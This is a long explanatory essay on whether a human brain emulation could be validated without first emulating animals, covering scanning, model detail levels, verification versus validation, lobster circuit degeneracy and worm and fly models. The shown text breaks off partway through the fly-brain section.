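# Validating a Human Brain Emulation Without Animal Emulations First

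## What brain emulation is and how far it has come

Whole brain emulation is the proposal to scan a particular brain in fine detail and build a computer model from the scan that works as that brain did. Nobody has done this for any mammal. In their roadmap *Whole Brain Emulation*, whose definitions the field still uses, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) expected researchers to start with worms and insects, then emulate a mouse or rat, then a larger mammal, and only then a person. Each working animal emulation in that sequence is an animal rung. The direct route would instead go from scanned human tissue to a running human emulation with no animal emulation in between.

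### What makes a model an emulation

A neuron is a cell that carries electrical signals. It passes them on mostly at synapses, junctions where one cell releases chemicals that make the next cell more or less likely to fire. A connectome is a map of the neurons in a nervous system and the synapses between them. It shows which cells connect, but not how strongly each synapse acts or how readily each cell fires. To build a working model from this map, researchers need a structure-to-function mapping, a set of rules that convert what a scan shows, such as the size of a synapse, into the model's parameters, such as the synapse's strength. Nobody has a reliable set of these rules yet.

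Sandberg and Bostrom borrowed the word "emulation" from computing, where one machine runs another's software by reproducing its low-level operations. A simulation matches a system's outputs, while an emulation also matches the internal chain of causes that produces them. In their notation, a brain in state x(t) with inputs I moves to state x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)) and produces outputs O(t) = g(x(t)). A model with its own state X(t) and rule F simulates the brain if, given the same inputs and nearly the same starting state, it produces the same outputs within some tolerance. It emulates the brain if F is also the same rule as f, up to a one-to-one relabelling of the states.

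Taken strictly, that definition probably rules out emulating any brain. Even three neurons can behave chaotically, so that two copies that start in slightly different states drift apart. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggested a looser standard, which requires only that the model's errors be smaller than the brain's own noise. The emulation may then behave differently from the original, as long as the original might have behaved that way.

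*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), a long survey of the field, keeps the distinction and illustrates it with a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model can reproduce the writer's style and opinions. Asked about a childhood memory that the diary omits, it will most likely invent one, whereas an emulation would retrieve the memory or report that there was none. A longer diary wouldn't solve this. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that a human brain has 10^14 or more synaptic strengths, scattered among some 10^22 possible connections, while even a recording of everything a person sensed and did in a lifetime would come to less than 2 × 10^14 bits.

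The neural networks in current AI systems are even further from the definition. The idea of many simple connected units came from neuroscience, but training sets the connections, which aren't copied from anyone's brain. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025), a short companion to the survey, treats modern AI architectures as fundamentally different. "Digital twin" is a looser term. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) describes a new project at Stanford that will train a model of the human brain on data that scientists plan to collect over five years, and reports that questions remain about its usefulness and feasibility. Such a model might predict brain activity very well, but it would still be a simulation unless someone could show that its internal workings also matched the brain's.

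### From tissue to running model

Sandberg and Bostrom divided the work into three stages, which they called scanning, translation and simulation.

Scanning begins with chemical fixation, which holds the tissue's structure in place. Technicians then cut the brain into sections, often only tens of nanometres thick, and image each one, usually with an electron microscope. The thinnest axons (the fibres that carry a neuron's output) are about 50 nanometres across or less, so the experts at Sandberg and Bostrom's 2007 workshop in Oxford thought the scan would have to resolve blocks of 5 × 5 × 50 nanometres.

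Translation turns the images into a model. Software aligns the sections, corrects distortions, fills in lost data, traces every branch of every neuron from one section to the next, and finds the synapses. People then proofread the result. Estimating what each component does is harder. The anatomy reveals some of this. For example, a synapse from a smooth neuron of a certain shape probably inhibits its target. But electron microscopy reveals little about neurotransmitters, receptors and ion channels (the pores that let current through a cell's membrane), and Zanichelli and colleagues point out that synaptic strength and excitability depend on these. To address this, researchers are developing expansion microscopy, which swells the tissue until a light microscope can resolve synapses, with molecular labels still attached.

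In the last stage, a computer runs the model, which is connected to a simulated or robotic body in some environment. People deprived of sensation or movement develop perceptual and intellectual deficits within a few days, so a human emulation without a body would probably not stay normal for long.

All three stages depend on the hypothesis that a brain can be emulated without understanding how it thinks. A full inventory of the parts, plus the rules by which each part responds to its neighbours, should be enough. Sandberg and Bostrom themselves qualified this, saying that in practice builders need some understanding of function to know which data matter and to test what they have built.

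The scan normally destroys the brain because no known method can image synapses through a living head. In cats, each heartbeat shifts the brain by 110 to 266 micrometres and each breath by 300 to 950, thousands of times the width of the finest axons. X-rays strong enough to image the tissue would injure it. Magnetic resonance imaging would not, but the diffusion of water molecules limits its resolution to about 7.7 micrometres, some 150 times the width of a 50-nanometre fibre. The only alternatives Sandberg and Bostrom could suggest were very invasive probes or speculative nanomachines.

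Slicing also loses whatever the brain held only as ongoing activity. They expected the emulation to have amnesia for the period just before the scan but to keep its identity, since people have recovered from coma and from near-drowning in cold water after their brain activity had temporarily stopped. A bigger problem for testing the emulation is that slicing destroys the original brain, so any recording of it alive has to be made before the scan.

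### How much detail is enough

How fine the model must be is an open question, and the answer fixes what the scan must capture. Sandberg and Bostrom adapted a scale of eleven levels from the neuroscientist John Fiala:

- Levels 1 to 3 describe the brain in abstract terms: first as modules that process information, then as connected regions, then as populations of neurons with average rates of activity.
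- Level 4 represents neurons that fire individual pulses, or spikes.
- Level 5 adds ion channels, currents and voltages within small compartments of each cell.
- Level 6 adds the concentrations of neurotransmitters and of the small molecules of metabolism.
- Levels 7 to 9 add proteins and gene expression, then the states of protein complexes, then their positions in the cell.
- Level 10 follows single molecules, and level 11 their quantum interactions.

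Simulating a brain at a finer scale requires less understanding of how the brain works but more computing power. Physicists understand molecules well, but simulating every molecule in a brain would take an impractically powerful computer. A model made of a few hundred modules would run on almost any computer, but no one knows what the modules do.

Workshop participants settled on levels 4 to 6 in an informal poll. Two were more hopeful about coarser models, and two thought that early emulations might need parts at level 8 or 9. Fiala thought that level 4 was the minimum needed to capture an individual brain, and that level 6 or finer was probably necessary to capture everything ion channels and proteins contribute to its computations.

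All of this assumes what physicists call scale separation, which means that above some level, fine detail matters only through a few summary quantities. Lasers have this property, so a model of the light they produce can ignore the individual atoms. Turbulent fluids lack it, and if brains do too, whole brain emulation is infeasible by any route. Seventeen years after the roadmap, Zanichelli and colleagues still list which biological details are necessary as an unresolved question.

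### Five nervous systems

Researchers have focused mostly on five species. The table draws on the survey by Zanichelli and colleagues, who call a model "whole brain" only if it includes at least 90% of the brain's neurons.

| Species | Neurons | Mapped down to synapses | Working emulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm (*C. elegans*) | About 300 | Entire nervous system, in several individuals | None; partial models reproduce some movements |
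| Fruit fly | About 140,000 in the brain; 166,000 with the nerve cord | Entire female brain; entire male brain and nerve cord | None; whole-brain models omit learning |
| Larval zebrafish | About 100,000 | Entire brain imaged; proofreading unfinished | None; models cover single circuits |
| Mouse | About 70 million | About 1 cubic millimetre of cortex, 0.2% of the brain | None; models cover patches of cortex |
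| Human | About 86 billion | About 1 cubic millimetre of cortex, 0.00007% of the brain | None; human-sized simulations lack a synaptic map |

The fly comes closest to being an exception. Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026), a post on a fund's blog, describes a March 2026 demonstration in which the company Eon Systems connected a model of 139,255 fly neurons to a simulated body, which walked, turned and groomed its antennae. The post calls this the first working digital brain of an animal. But it also says the model cannot form a memory, and Sandberg and Bostrom's milestone was an insect emulation "with learning". The post's figure of 91% accuracy in behaviour probably comes from a test of an earlier fly model and doesn't measure the quality of the walking. Zanichelli and colleagues give the same figure for that earlier model, which had no body, as the share of 164 experimental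 predictions that proved correct.

Maps of brain structure have advanced much faster than recordings of brain activity. No one has recorded 90% of any animal's neurons simultaneously at single-neuron resolution. The best attempts reach about 80% of the brain in larval zebrafish and about half of the neurons in the worm. In the mouse they reach roughly a million cells, or 1 to 2%, and only at the surface, because brain tissue scatters light. Zanichelli and colleagues expect this gap to persist, because only fixed tissue can sit under a microscope for years. They consider a complete recording of the human brain permanently out of reach, so a human emulation would have to take most of its parameters from structure, using rules already worked out elsewhere.

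### The step from mouse to human

A human brain has 86 billion neurons, about 1,230 times as many as a mouse brain's 70 million. A fly has about 470 times as many neurons as a worm, and a mouse about 500 times as many as a fly, so the step from mouse to human is the largest. For scanning, volume matters more than cell count. A human brain takes up about 1,200 cubic centimetres and a mouse brain less than half of one, a factor of roughly 2,700. At a resolution of 10 nanometres, images of a mouse brain would fill about one exabyte (a billion gigabytes), and images of a human brain would fill 2,000 to 2,800 times as much.

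In *Building Brains on a Computer*, Schons cites a 2023 Wellcome Trust estimate that mapping a mouse brain would cost $200–300 million for imaging, with 20 electron microscopes running for about five years, and a further $7–21 billion for human proofreading. Scaled up by volume, those 100 microscope-years become about 270,000 for a human brain, or 27,000 microscopes running for a decade, which is close to the figure of about 30,000 that Zanichelli and colleagues quote. The proofreading estimate is already becoming outdated, because better software has cut the cost of correcting cubic-millimetre volumes to about the cost of imaging them. The ratio of human to mouse costs stays the same, however. On volume alone, scanning a mouse first would add less than 0.1% to the cost of scanning a human, so saving money on the scan is a poor reason to skip the mouse.

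Computing power is less of an obstacle than it looks. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a simulation by Lu and colleagues that is the size of a human brain, with 86 billion simplified neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses. It ran on about 14,000 graphics processors, 65 to 119 times slower than real time. Lu's team estimated the wiring from brain scans with a resolution of three millimetres, so the model contains almost none of the information in a human brain, and no synapse in it corresponds to a particular synapse in a real one.

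Whether a human emulation could arrive early depends partly on which capability matures last. Sandberg and Bostrom reasoned that if computing power came last, emulations of ever more complex animals would appear one after another as machines improved. If scanning resolution, interpretation or the modelling of neurons came last, the field might jump quickly from simple organisms to complex ones, with society hardly prepared. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, the website that accompanies their survey, name data as the main bottleneck, ahead of hardware and algorithms. That is closer to the second case. But even after every scientific problem had been solved, the volume of a human brain would still cause a delay, and its length would depend on how much somebody was willing to spend.

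Published forecasts assume that emulations of smaller animals will come before human ones. Zanichelli and colleagues think faithful emulations of brains with fewer than a million neurons are increasingly plausible, potentially within the decade, at a cost in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* puts a human emulation a few decades away, with smaller animals first.

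### Whether an emulation would feel anything

An emulation might be sentient, meaning it might have experiences such as pain. If a brain state is painful because of what causes it and what it causes, then an emulation, which by definition reproduces those causal relations, should also reproduce the pain. This argument assumes multiple realizability, the philosophical view that the same mental state can occur in different physical materials. Sandberg and Bostrom listed this view as an assumption behind any emulation that has a mind, and thought that apparent success would be persuasive evidence for it.

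The philosopher John Searle rejected the premise, arguing in 1980 that conscious experience would gradually disappear if someone replaced a brain bit by bit with artificial parts. Behaviour can't easily settle the matter, because a good emulation of a person would talk about its feelings just as that person did, whether or not it had any. Both the 2008 roadmap and the 2025 survey leave the question aside.

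The same doubt applies to animal emulations built as steps toward a human one. If a human emulation can suffer, a mouse emulation presumably can too. Sandberg and Bostrom thought it conceivable that concern for animal welfare would one day extend to emulated animals.

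## What it means to validate an emulation

Engineers who build computer models distinguish verification from validation. Verification means checking that the software correctly computes the model its developers intended, while validation means checking that the model matches the real system well enough for its intended use. An emulation would need both, because software can correctly compute a model that doesn't match the brain.

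The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) has a standard for physics-based models of medical devices, *Assessing Credibility of Computational Modeling through Verification and Validation* (2018), which engineers usually call V&V 40. According to SimuTech Group's *New ASME V&V 40 Standard for Medical Devices Released*, it lists 13 credibility factors covering verification, validation and applicability, meaning how relevant the validation tests are to the model's intended use. ASME's *An Emerging Regulatory Framework for Medical Device Simulation* describes the standard as a framework for deciding how much rigour a use requires given its risks, rather than a step-by-step manual. Slides on the website of NIBIB, a US government institute for biomedical imaging, define credibility as trust in a model's predictions "within a context of use".

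V&V 40 doesn't cover brain emulation, but it is a useful analogy. It treats a model as valid only for a particular use. A brain model could be good enough for studying sleep rhythms but far too crude to run as a person. Applicability is likely to be the main obstacle for a first human emulation, since all the earlier tests will have been on something else, such as a mouse or a piece of human tissue.

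Verification is easier than validation. *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* (Lu, Du and colleagues, 2022) gives a good example from the human-sized simulation at Fudan University in Shanghai. The team ran a small test network inside the full simulation, on graphics processors, and again separately on an ordinary processor. The spikes matched to the millisecond, and the cells' voltages differed by less than one part in 10,000 over a simulated second. The team also compared time steps of one millisecond with steps a thousand times shorter. The voltages differed by about 5% over a second, and the error tended to grow in longer runs. The team accepted this because they were correcting the model against a brain scan every 0.8 seconds, but an emulation running on its own wouldn't have that correction. The paper calls these tests validation, but they compare the program only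 with other calculations, so a program could pass them even if its model didn't resemble any brain.

### What would count as success

Builders must specify a model's intended use before they can judge whether it is good enough. Sandberg and Bostrom describe successive levels of success criteria, from an inventory of parts to the survival of a person.

| Level | Name | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
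| 1a | Parts list | An inventory of the objects at a given scale, with their properties and interactions |
| 1b | Complete scan | A high-resolution 3D scan of an entire brain |
| 2 | Brain database | Scan and parts list combined, so that each object in the scan has a counterpart in the model |
| 3 | Functional brain emulation | A substantial range of the species' basic brain activity, such as slow-wave sleep or wakefulness |
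| 4 | Species-generic emulation | The species' full range of behaviour and capacity to learn |
| 5 | Individual brain emulation | Activity characteristic of one particular brain, with most of its memories and skills |
| 6a | Social role-fit emulation | The ability to fill a human role, such as a job; at the limit, people who knew the original can't tell the two apart |
| 6b | Mind emulation | Conscious experience of the kind the original brain would have produced |
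| 6c | Personal identity emulation | Being a continuation of the original person |

Levels 1a to 2 are collections of data, which Sandberg and Bostrom didn't count as emulations. They set aside levels 6a to 6c as poorly understood and hard to test, and said it wasn't obvious how far success at levels 4 and 5 would also lead to success at levels 6a to 6c.

The upper levels contain three targets that call for different evidence. An emulation of a brain typical of its species has to fall within the normal human range, so researchers can compare it with recordings from many people. An emulation of a particular brain has to match that brain, so researchers need recordings of the donor made before the scan. For animals, Sandberg and Bostrom suggest training the individual before scanning it, then checking whether the emulation still gives the trained response. An emulation of a particular person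 is even harder to validate. Friends of the donor could test level 6a by questioning the emulation and looking for answers the donor would not give, but there is no agreed test for whether it has experiences or is the same person.

An emulation can meet one of these targets and fail another. A healthy, talkative emulation with the wrong memories would be typical of its species but would fail as a copy of the donor. An emulation that kept all the donor's memories but couldn't form new ones would fall short of level 4.

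### Why tested parts don't guarantee a working whole

Sandberg and Bostrom wanted validation at every stage: the scan, its interpretation, the neuron models, the software and the finished emulation. In 2008 they thought neuroscience was still in an early "debugging" phase, in which laboratories replicated results or investigated surprising ones but seldom tested their methods systematically. They proposed testing reconstruction software on phantom datasets. A program would generate an artificial network with fully known wiring and cut it into virtual slices, and researchers would measure how much of the wiring the software recovered. They also suggested building one model in the greatest possible detail and removing detail until its behaviour changed.

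Tests of the model itself come in tiers. A component check compares a modelled cell, synapse or small circuit with measurements from real tissue, such as a living slice of brain. Tests of larger circuits and whole regions come next. At the top, a whole-system check compares the complete emulation's activity or behaviour with a real brain's. Builders can't validate a human emulation by testing only its parts, because success at the lower tiers doesn't guarantee success at the top, and the best evidence for this comes from studies of lobsters.

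A lobster's stomatogastric ganglion is a small cluster of neurons that drives its stomach muscles. One of its circuits produces the pyloric rhythm, in which three groups of cells fire bursts in a fixed order, repeating about every 1.5 seconds. Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004), in *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters*, modelled this circuit as three neurons joined by seven inhibitory synapses. They used five versions of the pacemaker neuron, five of the second neuron and six of the third, all of which behaved like real cells recorded in isolation. They gave each synapse one of five or six strengths, from 0 nanosiemens (no synapse) to 100 (enough to hold the target cell's voltage almost constant). They then simulated all 20,250,000 combinations (5⁶ × 6⁴).

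About 20% of them, or 4,047,375, fired in the right order. Prinz and her colleagues then applied a stricter test based on recordings from 99 lobsters. A circuit passed only if 15 features of its rhythm, such as the length of each burst and the gaps between bursts, fell within two standard deviations of the lobsters' average. That left 452,516 circuits, or 2.2% of the original set.

Every cell in the study had passed a component check, but most of the circuits failed. Many failed because of the synapse strengths, which the team had varied on purpose, but the cells mattered too. When the team held the synapses fixed and swapped one acceptable set of cells for another, a circuit with a normal rhythm could end up with a silent cell or with bursts in the wrong order. The standard for accepting individual cells was too loose to determine how they would behave together.

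A whole brain adds further difficulties. Tests of individual components can't reveal a component that nobody thought to model. Tangermann's *Scientists Preparing to Simulate Human Brain on Supercomputer* reports that Markus Diesmann, who leads brain simulation work at the Jülich Research Centre in Germany, told New Scientist that large networks do qualitatively different things from small ones. Small disturbances also spread fast. EBRAINS's *Spiking neural networks reach a new level* describes a model of one hemisphere of human cortex, with 3.5 million neurons and over 42 billion synapses, in which the effect of a single spike spread through the network almost as quickly as the signal delays allowed. A whole-system check therefore has to compare patterns of activity and behaviour, which is a looser test than matching individual spikes.

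### Many models can fit one recording

The lobster study also shows the reverse problem, that many different sets of parameters can produce the same observed activity. Neuroscientists call this degeneracy. The 452,516 successful circuits had very little in common. All 150 combinations of cells appeared among them, and six of the seven synapses occurred at every strength from zero to the maximum. The exception was the synapse from the second neuron to the third, which exceeded 3 nanosiemens in only 0.1% of the successful circuits.

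Requiring a closer match also failed to determine the circuit's parameters. Prinz and colleagues picked three successful circuits, one fast, one medium and one slow, and looked for others that came within 10% of each on all 15 features. They found 534, 633 and 207 respectively, and most of the synapse strengths still covered the full range. On the ladder, the comparison with 99 lobsters resembles a test for a typical brain, and the 10% test resembles one for a particular brain.

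Later models of the same rhythm support this. In *When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level properties?*, 7 of 15 parameters spanned more than 94% of their allowed range across a set of circuits with closely matching rhythms. *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances* reports that the rhythm tolerates errors in the synapses better than errors in the cells' own ion channels. This is awkward for brain emulation because electron microscopes barely show those channels.

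In *Models Wagging the Dog*, Nowotny and Rabinovich questioned whether a database of models can show how real circuits are built. Their doubt is reasonable, since real lobsters may keep their parameters within tighter limits than the simulations allowed. But the simulations are enough to show what matters for validation, which is that a matching rhythm doesn't reveal which parameters produced it.

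This matters most when conditions change. A made-up cell shows why. Suppose its voltage V settles at an average of the voltages E towards which its open channels pull it, weighted by their conductances g (how easily they pass current):

V = (g₁E₁ + g₂E₂) / (g₁ + g₂)

Let E₁ be 0 millivolts and E₂ be −70. A leaky model with conductances of 10 and 90 and a tight model with conductances of 1 and 9 both settle at −63 millivolts, so you can't tell them apart by recording that voltage. Suppose a hormone then opens a third set of channels, with a conductance of 10, that pulls the cell towards −90 millivolts. The tight model drops to −76.5 millivolts and the leaky one only to about −65.5, so the tight model might stop firing while the leaky one continues.

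Testing both cells with a sudden pulse of current would have revealed the difference earlier. If they store charge equally well, the tight one responds ten times more slowly. Prinz and colleagues similarly suggested that requiring models of the lobster circuit to respond correctly to neuromodulators, chemicals that alter how the whole circuit behaves, could rule some of them out. But in later simulations, models that also responded correctly to dopamine still differed widely in some parameters.

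Degeneracy is a smaller problem for parameters that builders can read directly from a scan than for those they have to tune. Until someone finds reliable rules for inferring function from structure, builders will have to tune many parameters, so a good score on the recordings used for tuning is weak evidence. They need to hold some recordings back, preferably from conditions unlike those they tuned on, because an emulation with a simulated body and simulated hormones will face such conditions as soon as it starts running.

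### Human-sized simulations

The Fudan model shows the gap between fitting and predicting. Lu's team built it from MRI scans of one of the paper's authors and compared it with his functional MRI (fMRI), which tracks blood oxygen as an indirect sign of neural activity. They tuned the strengths of the model's synapses until its simulated blood-oxygen signal followed his scan at rest. The correlation averaged 0.93 across the brain, where 1 would be a perfect match. But they calculated it on the same recording they had used for tuning, with the time lag that gave the best agreement.

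In a harder test, the man looked at pictures in 30 trials and rated how pleasant he found them. The team fitted the model's input to his recorded activity in the primary visual cortex, then let the signal spread through the rest of the model. The correlation reached 0.98 in the input region. Over the whole brain it averaged 0.53, with 0.79 in the cerebellum, 0.37 in the regions beneath the cortex and 0.35 in the brainstem. The average is well above zero, so the model clearly contained some real information about his brain, but it is also far below 0.93.

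We also can't learn much about the 86 billion neurons from the fMRI match. Lu and colleagues tuned a version with 200 million neurons and about 100 synapses per neuron. They then drew the full model's synaptic strengths at random from the distributions they had estimated, and report that larger networks built this way give highly consistent fMRI signals. This saves a great deal of computing, but it also means that we can barely use fMRI to tell the full model from one with 0.2% of its neurons. They admit that matching fMRI does little to validate the model's value for neuroscience, and that they left out synaptic delays and learning.

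Lu, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Digital Twin Brain*, had submitted the same model for the Gordon Bell Prize, an award for supercomputing. They compare a dozen earlier large simulations by number of neurons and synapses, firing rate, speed, time resolution and type of wiring, but not by agreement with a real brain. That omission is reasonable for a computing prize, though it shows that large simulations have competed mainly on size and speed.

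In *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs*, Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues (2025) estimate that their method could run 20 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses, roughly the size of the human cortex, on the JUPITER supercomputer at Jülich. Tangermann reported this extrapolation as a demonstration. The largest network the team ran had 230 million randomly wired neurons, on a different supercomputer, and they compared its construction time and memory use with their own estimates. They also ran a more realistic model of 32 visual areas in macaque cortex, with 4.1 million neurons, and compared its spiking statistics with those from an earlier version of their code. They call this comparison validation, but by the engineers' definition it is verification. Any emulation would need to load a complete connectome from a file efficiently, which they leave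 to future work.

*CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer and larger simulation, with 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses, run on the LineShine supercomputer in Shenzhen using a model derived from MRI. It reports 24.44 quadrillion calculations per second, and 91% efficiency as the model and the number of processors grew together. To save memory, the program can regenerate synapses when it needs them instead of storing them. This works only because the wiring was generated by a rule. Nobody has a rule that would regenerate the synapses of a real brain, so an emulation would have to store the scanned synapses.

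None of these models is based on a synaptic scan, so none meets even level 1b of the ladder. Thomas Nowotny, who criticized the lobster study, told New Scientist that researchers can build simulations as large as a brain but can't simulate the brain itself.

### Climbing by species or by part

Nobody can test a human emulation before it exists, so builders have to gain confidence from something smaller. They can emulate a series of animal species before emulating a person, or they can work with human brains throughout, starting with single cells and small circuits, moving on to regions, and assembling the whole brain at the end. The direct route, which skips animal emulations, depends on the second approach.

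Sandberg and Bostrom's plan includes both. Alongside the animal emulations, they list "partial emulations" of systems such as the retina or a circuit in the visual cortex. They thought the retina especially promising because it is accessible and well studied. Its output would also provide a known input for a model of the next stage, the lateral geniculate nucleus, which relays signals to the visual cortex. They warned that partial emulation would not be easy for some other heavily studied systems, including the hippocampus, because researchers know too little about their inputs, outputs and function.

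The neuroscientist Randal Koene, who took part in the 2007 workshop on whole brain emulation, put more weight on the brain's parts. In MIRI's 2014 interview *Randal A Koene on Whole Brain Emulation*, he objected that the workshop's paper dealt almost entirely with acquiring the brain's structure and neglected system identification, the engineering term for working out the rules inside a black box. He proposed breaking the brain into pieces small enough to make system identification feasible, as Ted Berger had done on a small scale in his work on neural prostheses. Researchers can break down a mouse brain in the same way, so his proposal isn't an argument for skipping animals.

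Working up to a human emulation by species and working up by brain part leave different things untested. Each step up by species ends with a test of a complete brain with a body, but rules that hold for mouse neurons may fail for human ones. In the part-by-part approach, the cells are human from the start, but the first complete brain and body to be tested is the human emulation itself.

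## Why roadmaps put animal brains first

Small brains are easier to scan, store and run than large ones, so it was natural to plan on emulating animals before people. But the plan also rests on an argument about evidence. No single source sets this argument out in full, and the version here is a reconstruction from the two main surveys of the field, by Sandberg and Bostrom in 2008 and Zanichelli and colleagues in 2025:

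1. To validate an emulation, researchers need the wiring and the activity of the same brain.
2. Only in animals can they record much of a brain and then destroy it for a scan.
3. Errors cost less to find in a small brain than in a large one.
4. The behaviour of a complete animal exposes errors that component checks miss.

If these premises are right, builders who skip animal emulations give up the best evidence they could get about whether their methods work. But each premise holds much better for some animals and some kinds of error than for others.

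In Sandberg and Bostrom's plan, each animal tests something different. The roundworm, which has a fixed set of neurons, would be the first complete run of the method, on a very simple nervous system. A snail or insect capable of learning would show whether an emulation behaves appropriately. A mouse or rat would show that the method can handle mammalian anatomy. Larger mammals would provide more evidence on how well individuality, memory and skills survive, and a chance to study safety before anyone emulates a person.

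Because recordings of mammalian brains will stay sparse, Zanichelli and colleagues want researchers to learn the mapping from structure to function in small animals, where they can measure nearly everything, and then apply it to scans of larger brains. They also expect validated emulations of small animals to help justify the cost of mammalian projects.

### Wiring and activity from one brain

Suppose researchers record brain activity in one mouse, scan the brain of another, and build a model from the scan. If the model fails to reproduce the recording, the model may be wrong or the two mice may have different brains, and the researchers can't tell which from the data.

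How much this matters depends on how alike individuals are. Zanichelli and colleagues cite studies in which 40 to 50% of synaptic connections could differ between roundworms of the same age and sex, even though roundworms have a reputation for being nearly identical. However, the best fly models score well even though the wiring and the test results come from different flies. So researchers can validate a model of a typical fly without matched data, at least for circuits that vary little between individuals. This conclusion doesn't extend to an emulation of one particular brain, with its own memories.

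Matched data are rare even in animals. The larval zebrafish comes closest to meeting the argument's requirements. Its neurons fire spikes, as ours do. It is transparent and breathes through its skin until about its fifteenth day, so researchers can hold it in gel and image its brain without paralysing or anaesthetising it. They have recorded activity across most of the brain, though too slowly to catch every spike, and have imaged whole brains at synaptic resolution. The milestones in the 2008 roadmap nevertheless go from worm to insect to rodent and leave out fish.

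The argument applies much less well to the mouse, because nobody can record more than 1 or 2% of its neurons at once. That is still far more than in people, where recordings are made in clinics and sample extremely small volumes. The most complete evidence therefore comes from the brains least like our own. *The State of Brain Emulation Report 2025 launched*, an announcement of the 2025 survey, calls it plausible that someone will soon record individual spikes across a whole brain, but only in an animal with fewer than a million neurons, and a mouse has 70 million.

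### Forty years with the worm's map

In 1986 White and colleagues published the first map of a complete nervous system, the roundworm's, after 15 years of work. They traced neurons with coloured pens on printed micrographs. They found about 5,000 chemical synapses, 2,000 connections to muscles and 600 gap junctions (direct electrical links between cells), but there is still no accepted emulation of the worm.

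Part of the trouble was the map itself, which combined data from five animals, including a larva and a male. A bigger problem was that it left out the neurons' electrical properties. Direct measurements of these are scarce because researchers have to cut through the worm's outer layer and record from one or a few cells while it can't move. OpenWorm, an open project that began in 2011, had to infer many ion-channel values from related channels in other species.

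Recordings of neural activity also came late. Nobody could switch on a worm's neurons with light until 2005, and a crawling worm bends and stretches its nervous system, so cells are hard to follow from one image to the next. By 2023 Atanas and colleagues had recorded about 150 head neurons in each of some 60 freely moving worms, for 16 minutes per worm at 1.7 images a second. Zanichelli and colleagues also blame the way the field is organized. Many groups study the worm, but none has all the skills an emulation needs, so the data are scattered and in different formats.

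Existing models are partial. OpenWorm's simulated worm can crawl, but signals run only from its nervous system to its body. BAAIWorm, which Zhao and colleagues introduced in 2024, also sends signals from the body back to the nervous system. It has detailed models of 136 of the worm's 300 neurons, and its simulated body zigzags towards an attractive chemical. The team checked five of the neurons against direct electrical recordings and derived parameters for the others by grouping them by function. They then adjusted the synapses until the network's pattern of correlations resembled the pattern in calcium recordings, with a mean squared error of 0.076. Since they tuned the model to reproduce that kind of data, the low error is weak evidence that the synapses are right.

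Simeon and colleagues instead ignored the wiring and trained neural networks on recordings from 284 worms to predict what each neuron would do next. The predictions stayed accurate for roughly 20 seconds at most. Zanichelli and colleagues report that, given the rate at which more data improved the predictions, extending them from about 20 time steps to 180 would take recordings from some 8,400 worms. Even with that much data, the result would be a simulation rather than an emulation.

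### What happened when researchers stimulated the worm's neurons one by one

In the hardest test of the worm's map so far, Randi, Sharma and colleagues at Princeton engineered worms whose neurons respond to one colour of light and glow when active (*Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, 2023). They immobilised 113 worms, stimulated one neuron every 30 seconds for up to 40 minutes, and recorded how the others responded. The recordings covered 186 of the 188 neurons in the head and 23,433 pairs, 66% of those possible. In 1,310 of the recorded pairs (6%), stimulating one neuron reliably changed the activity of the other.

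Two neurons with a direct connection were more likely to pass a signal than two neurons several steps apart. But many directly connected pairs showed no response, and some pairs with no direct connection responded strongly.

Signals can take indirect routes, so a fair comparison needs more than synapse counts. Randi and colleagues built a model of the whole network, with connection strengths from the connectome, signs (excitatory or inhibitory) from gene expression, and standard assumptions about timing. They stimulated each model neuron in turn and compared the predicted responses with the measured ones using

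R² = 1 − Σ(measured − predicted)² / Σ(measured − average)²

A perfect model scores 1, and a model that does no better than always guessing the average response scores 0. The worm model scored below 0, even after the team rescaled its predictions to fit as well as possible.

One possible explanation was that the map's connections were right but their strengths in the model were wrong. So the team fitted the strengths and signs to the measurements, using only the connections in the map. The model's agreement with the measurements improved but was still poor.

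They then tested 18 mutant worms with a defect in dense-core vesicles, the packets from which neurons release neuropeptides and some other chemicals. These chemicals can drift to cells that have no synaptic connection to the sender, a process called extrasynaptic signalling. The wiring predicted the mutants' responses somewhat better than those of normal worms. In 53 pairs of neurons, a signal passed in normal worms but not in mutants, so those neurons may communicate only through extrasynaptic signalling. Some of these signals arrived in less than a second. One neuron, RID, strongly activated three types of cell that the model predicted would stay silent. The shortest wired routes to them depended on single-contact synapses that appear in only one of four mapped worms.

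The comparison set responses pooled from many worms against wiring from other worms, so some of the mismatch may be individual variation. The engineered worms also crawled at only 0.02 millimetres a second, compared with 0.15 for normal worms, and the model's assumptions about timing may be wrong. But none of these problems easily explains the results for RID, whose signals weakened or disappeared in the mutants.

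Animal emulations should catch this sort of error. A perfect synaptic map of a worm would still omit some of its fast signals, and researchers learned this from an animal that costs almost nothing to keep. How far it applies to people is less clear. Randi and colleagues point out that diffusion suits a very small animal, and the size of mammalian brains might limit how fast or how far such signals travel. But mammals use neuropeptides too, so someone will have to measure this in a mammal.

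Modellers have begun to use the atlas as a benchmark. In *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics*, the team stimulated a core set of simulated neurons one at a time and compared the results with the atlas. *Synchronization properties in C. elegans* compares groups of neurons in its model with groups in the atlas, but its simulations leave out extrasynaptic signalling.

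### A whole fly brain with one adjustable number

The fly has hundreds of times as many neurons as the worm, yet models built from its wiring have done better. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, simulated 127,400 neurons. The FlyWire connectome told them which neurons connect and through how many synapses, and software predictions of each neuron's transmitter told them whether it excites or inhibits its targets. Almost everything else was an assumption. Every neuron follows the same rule:

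dv/dt = (g − (v − V_rest)) / T

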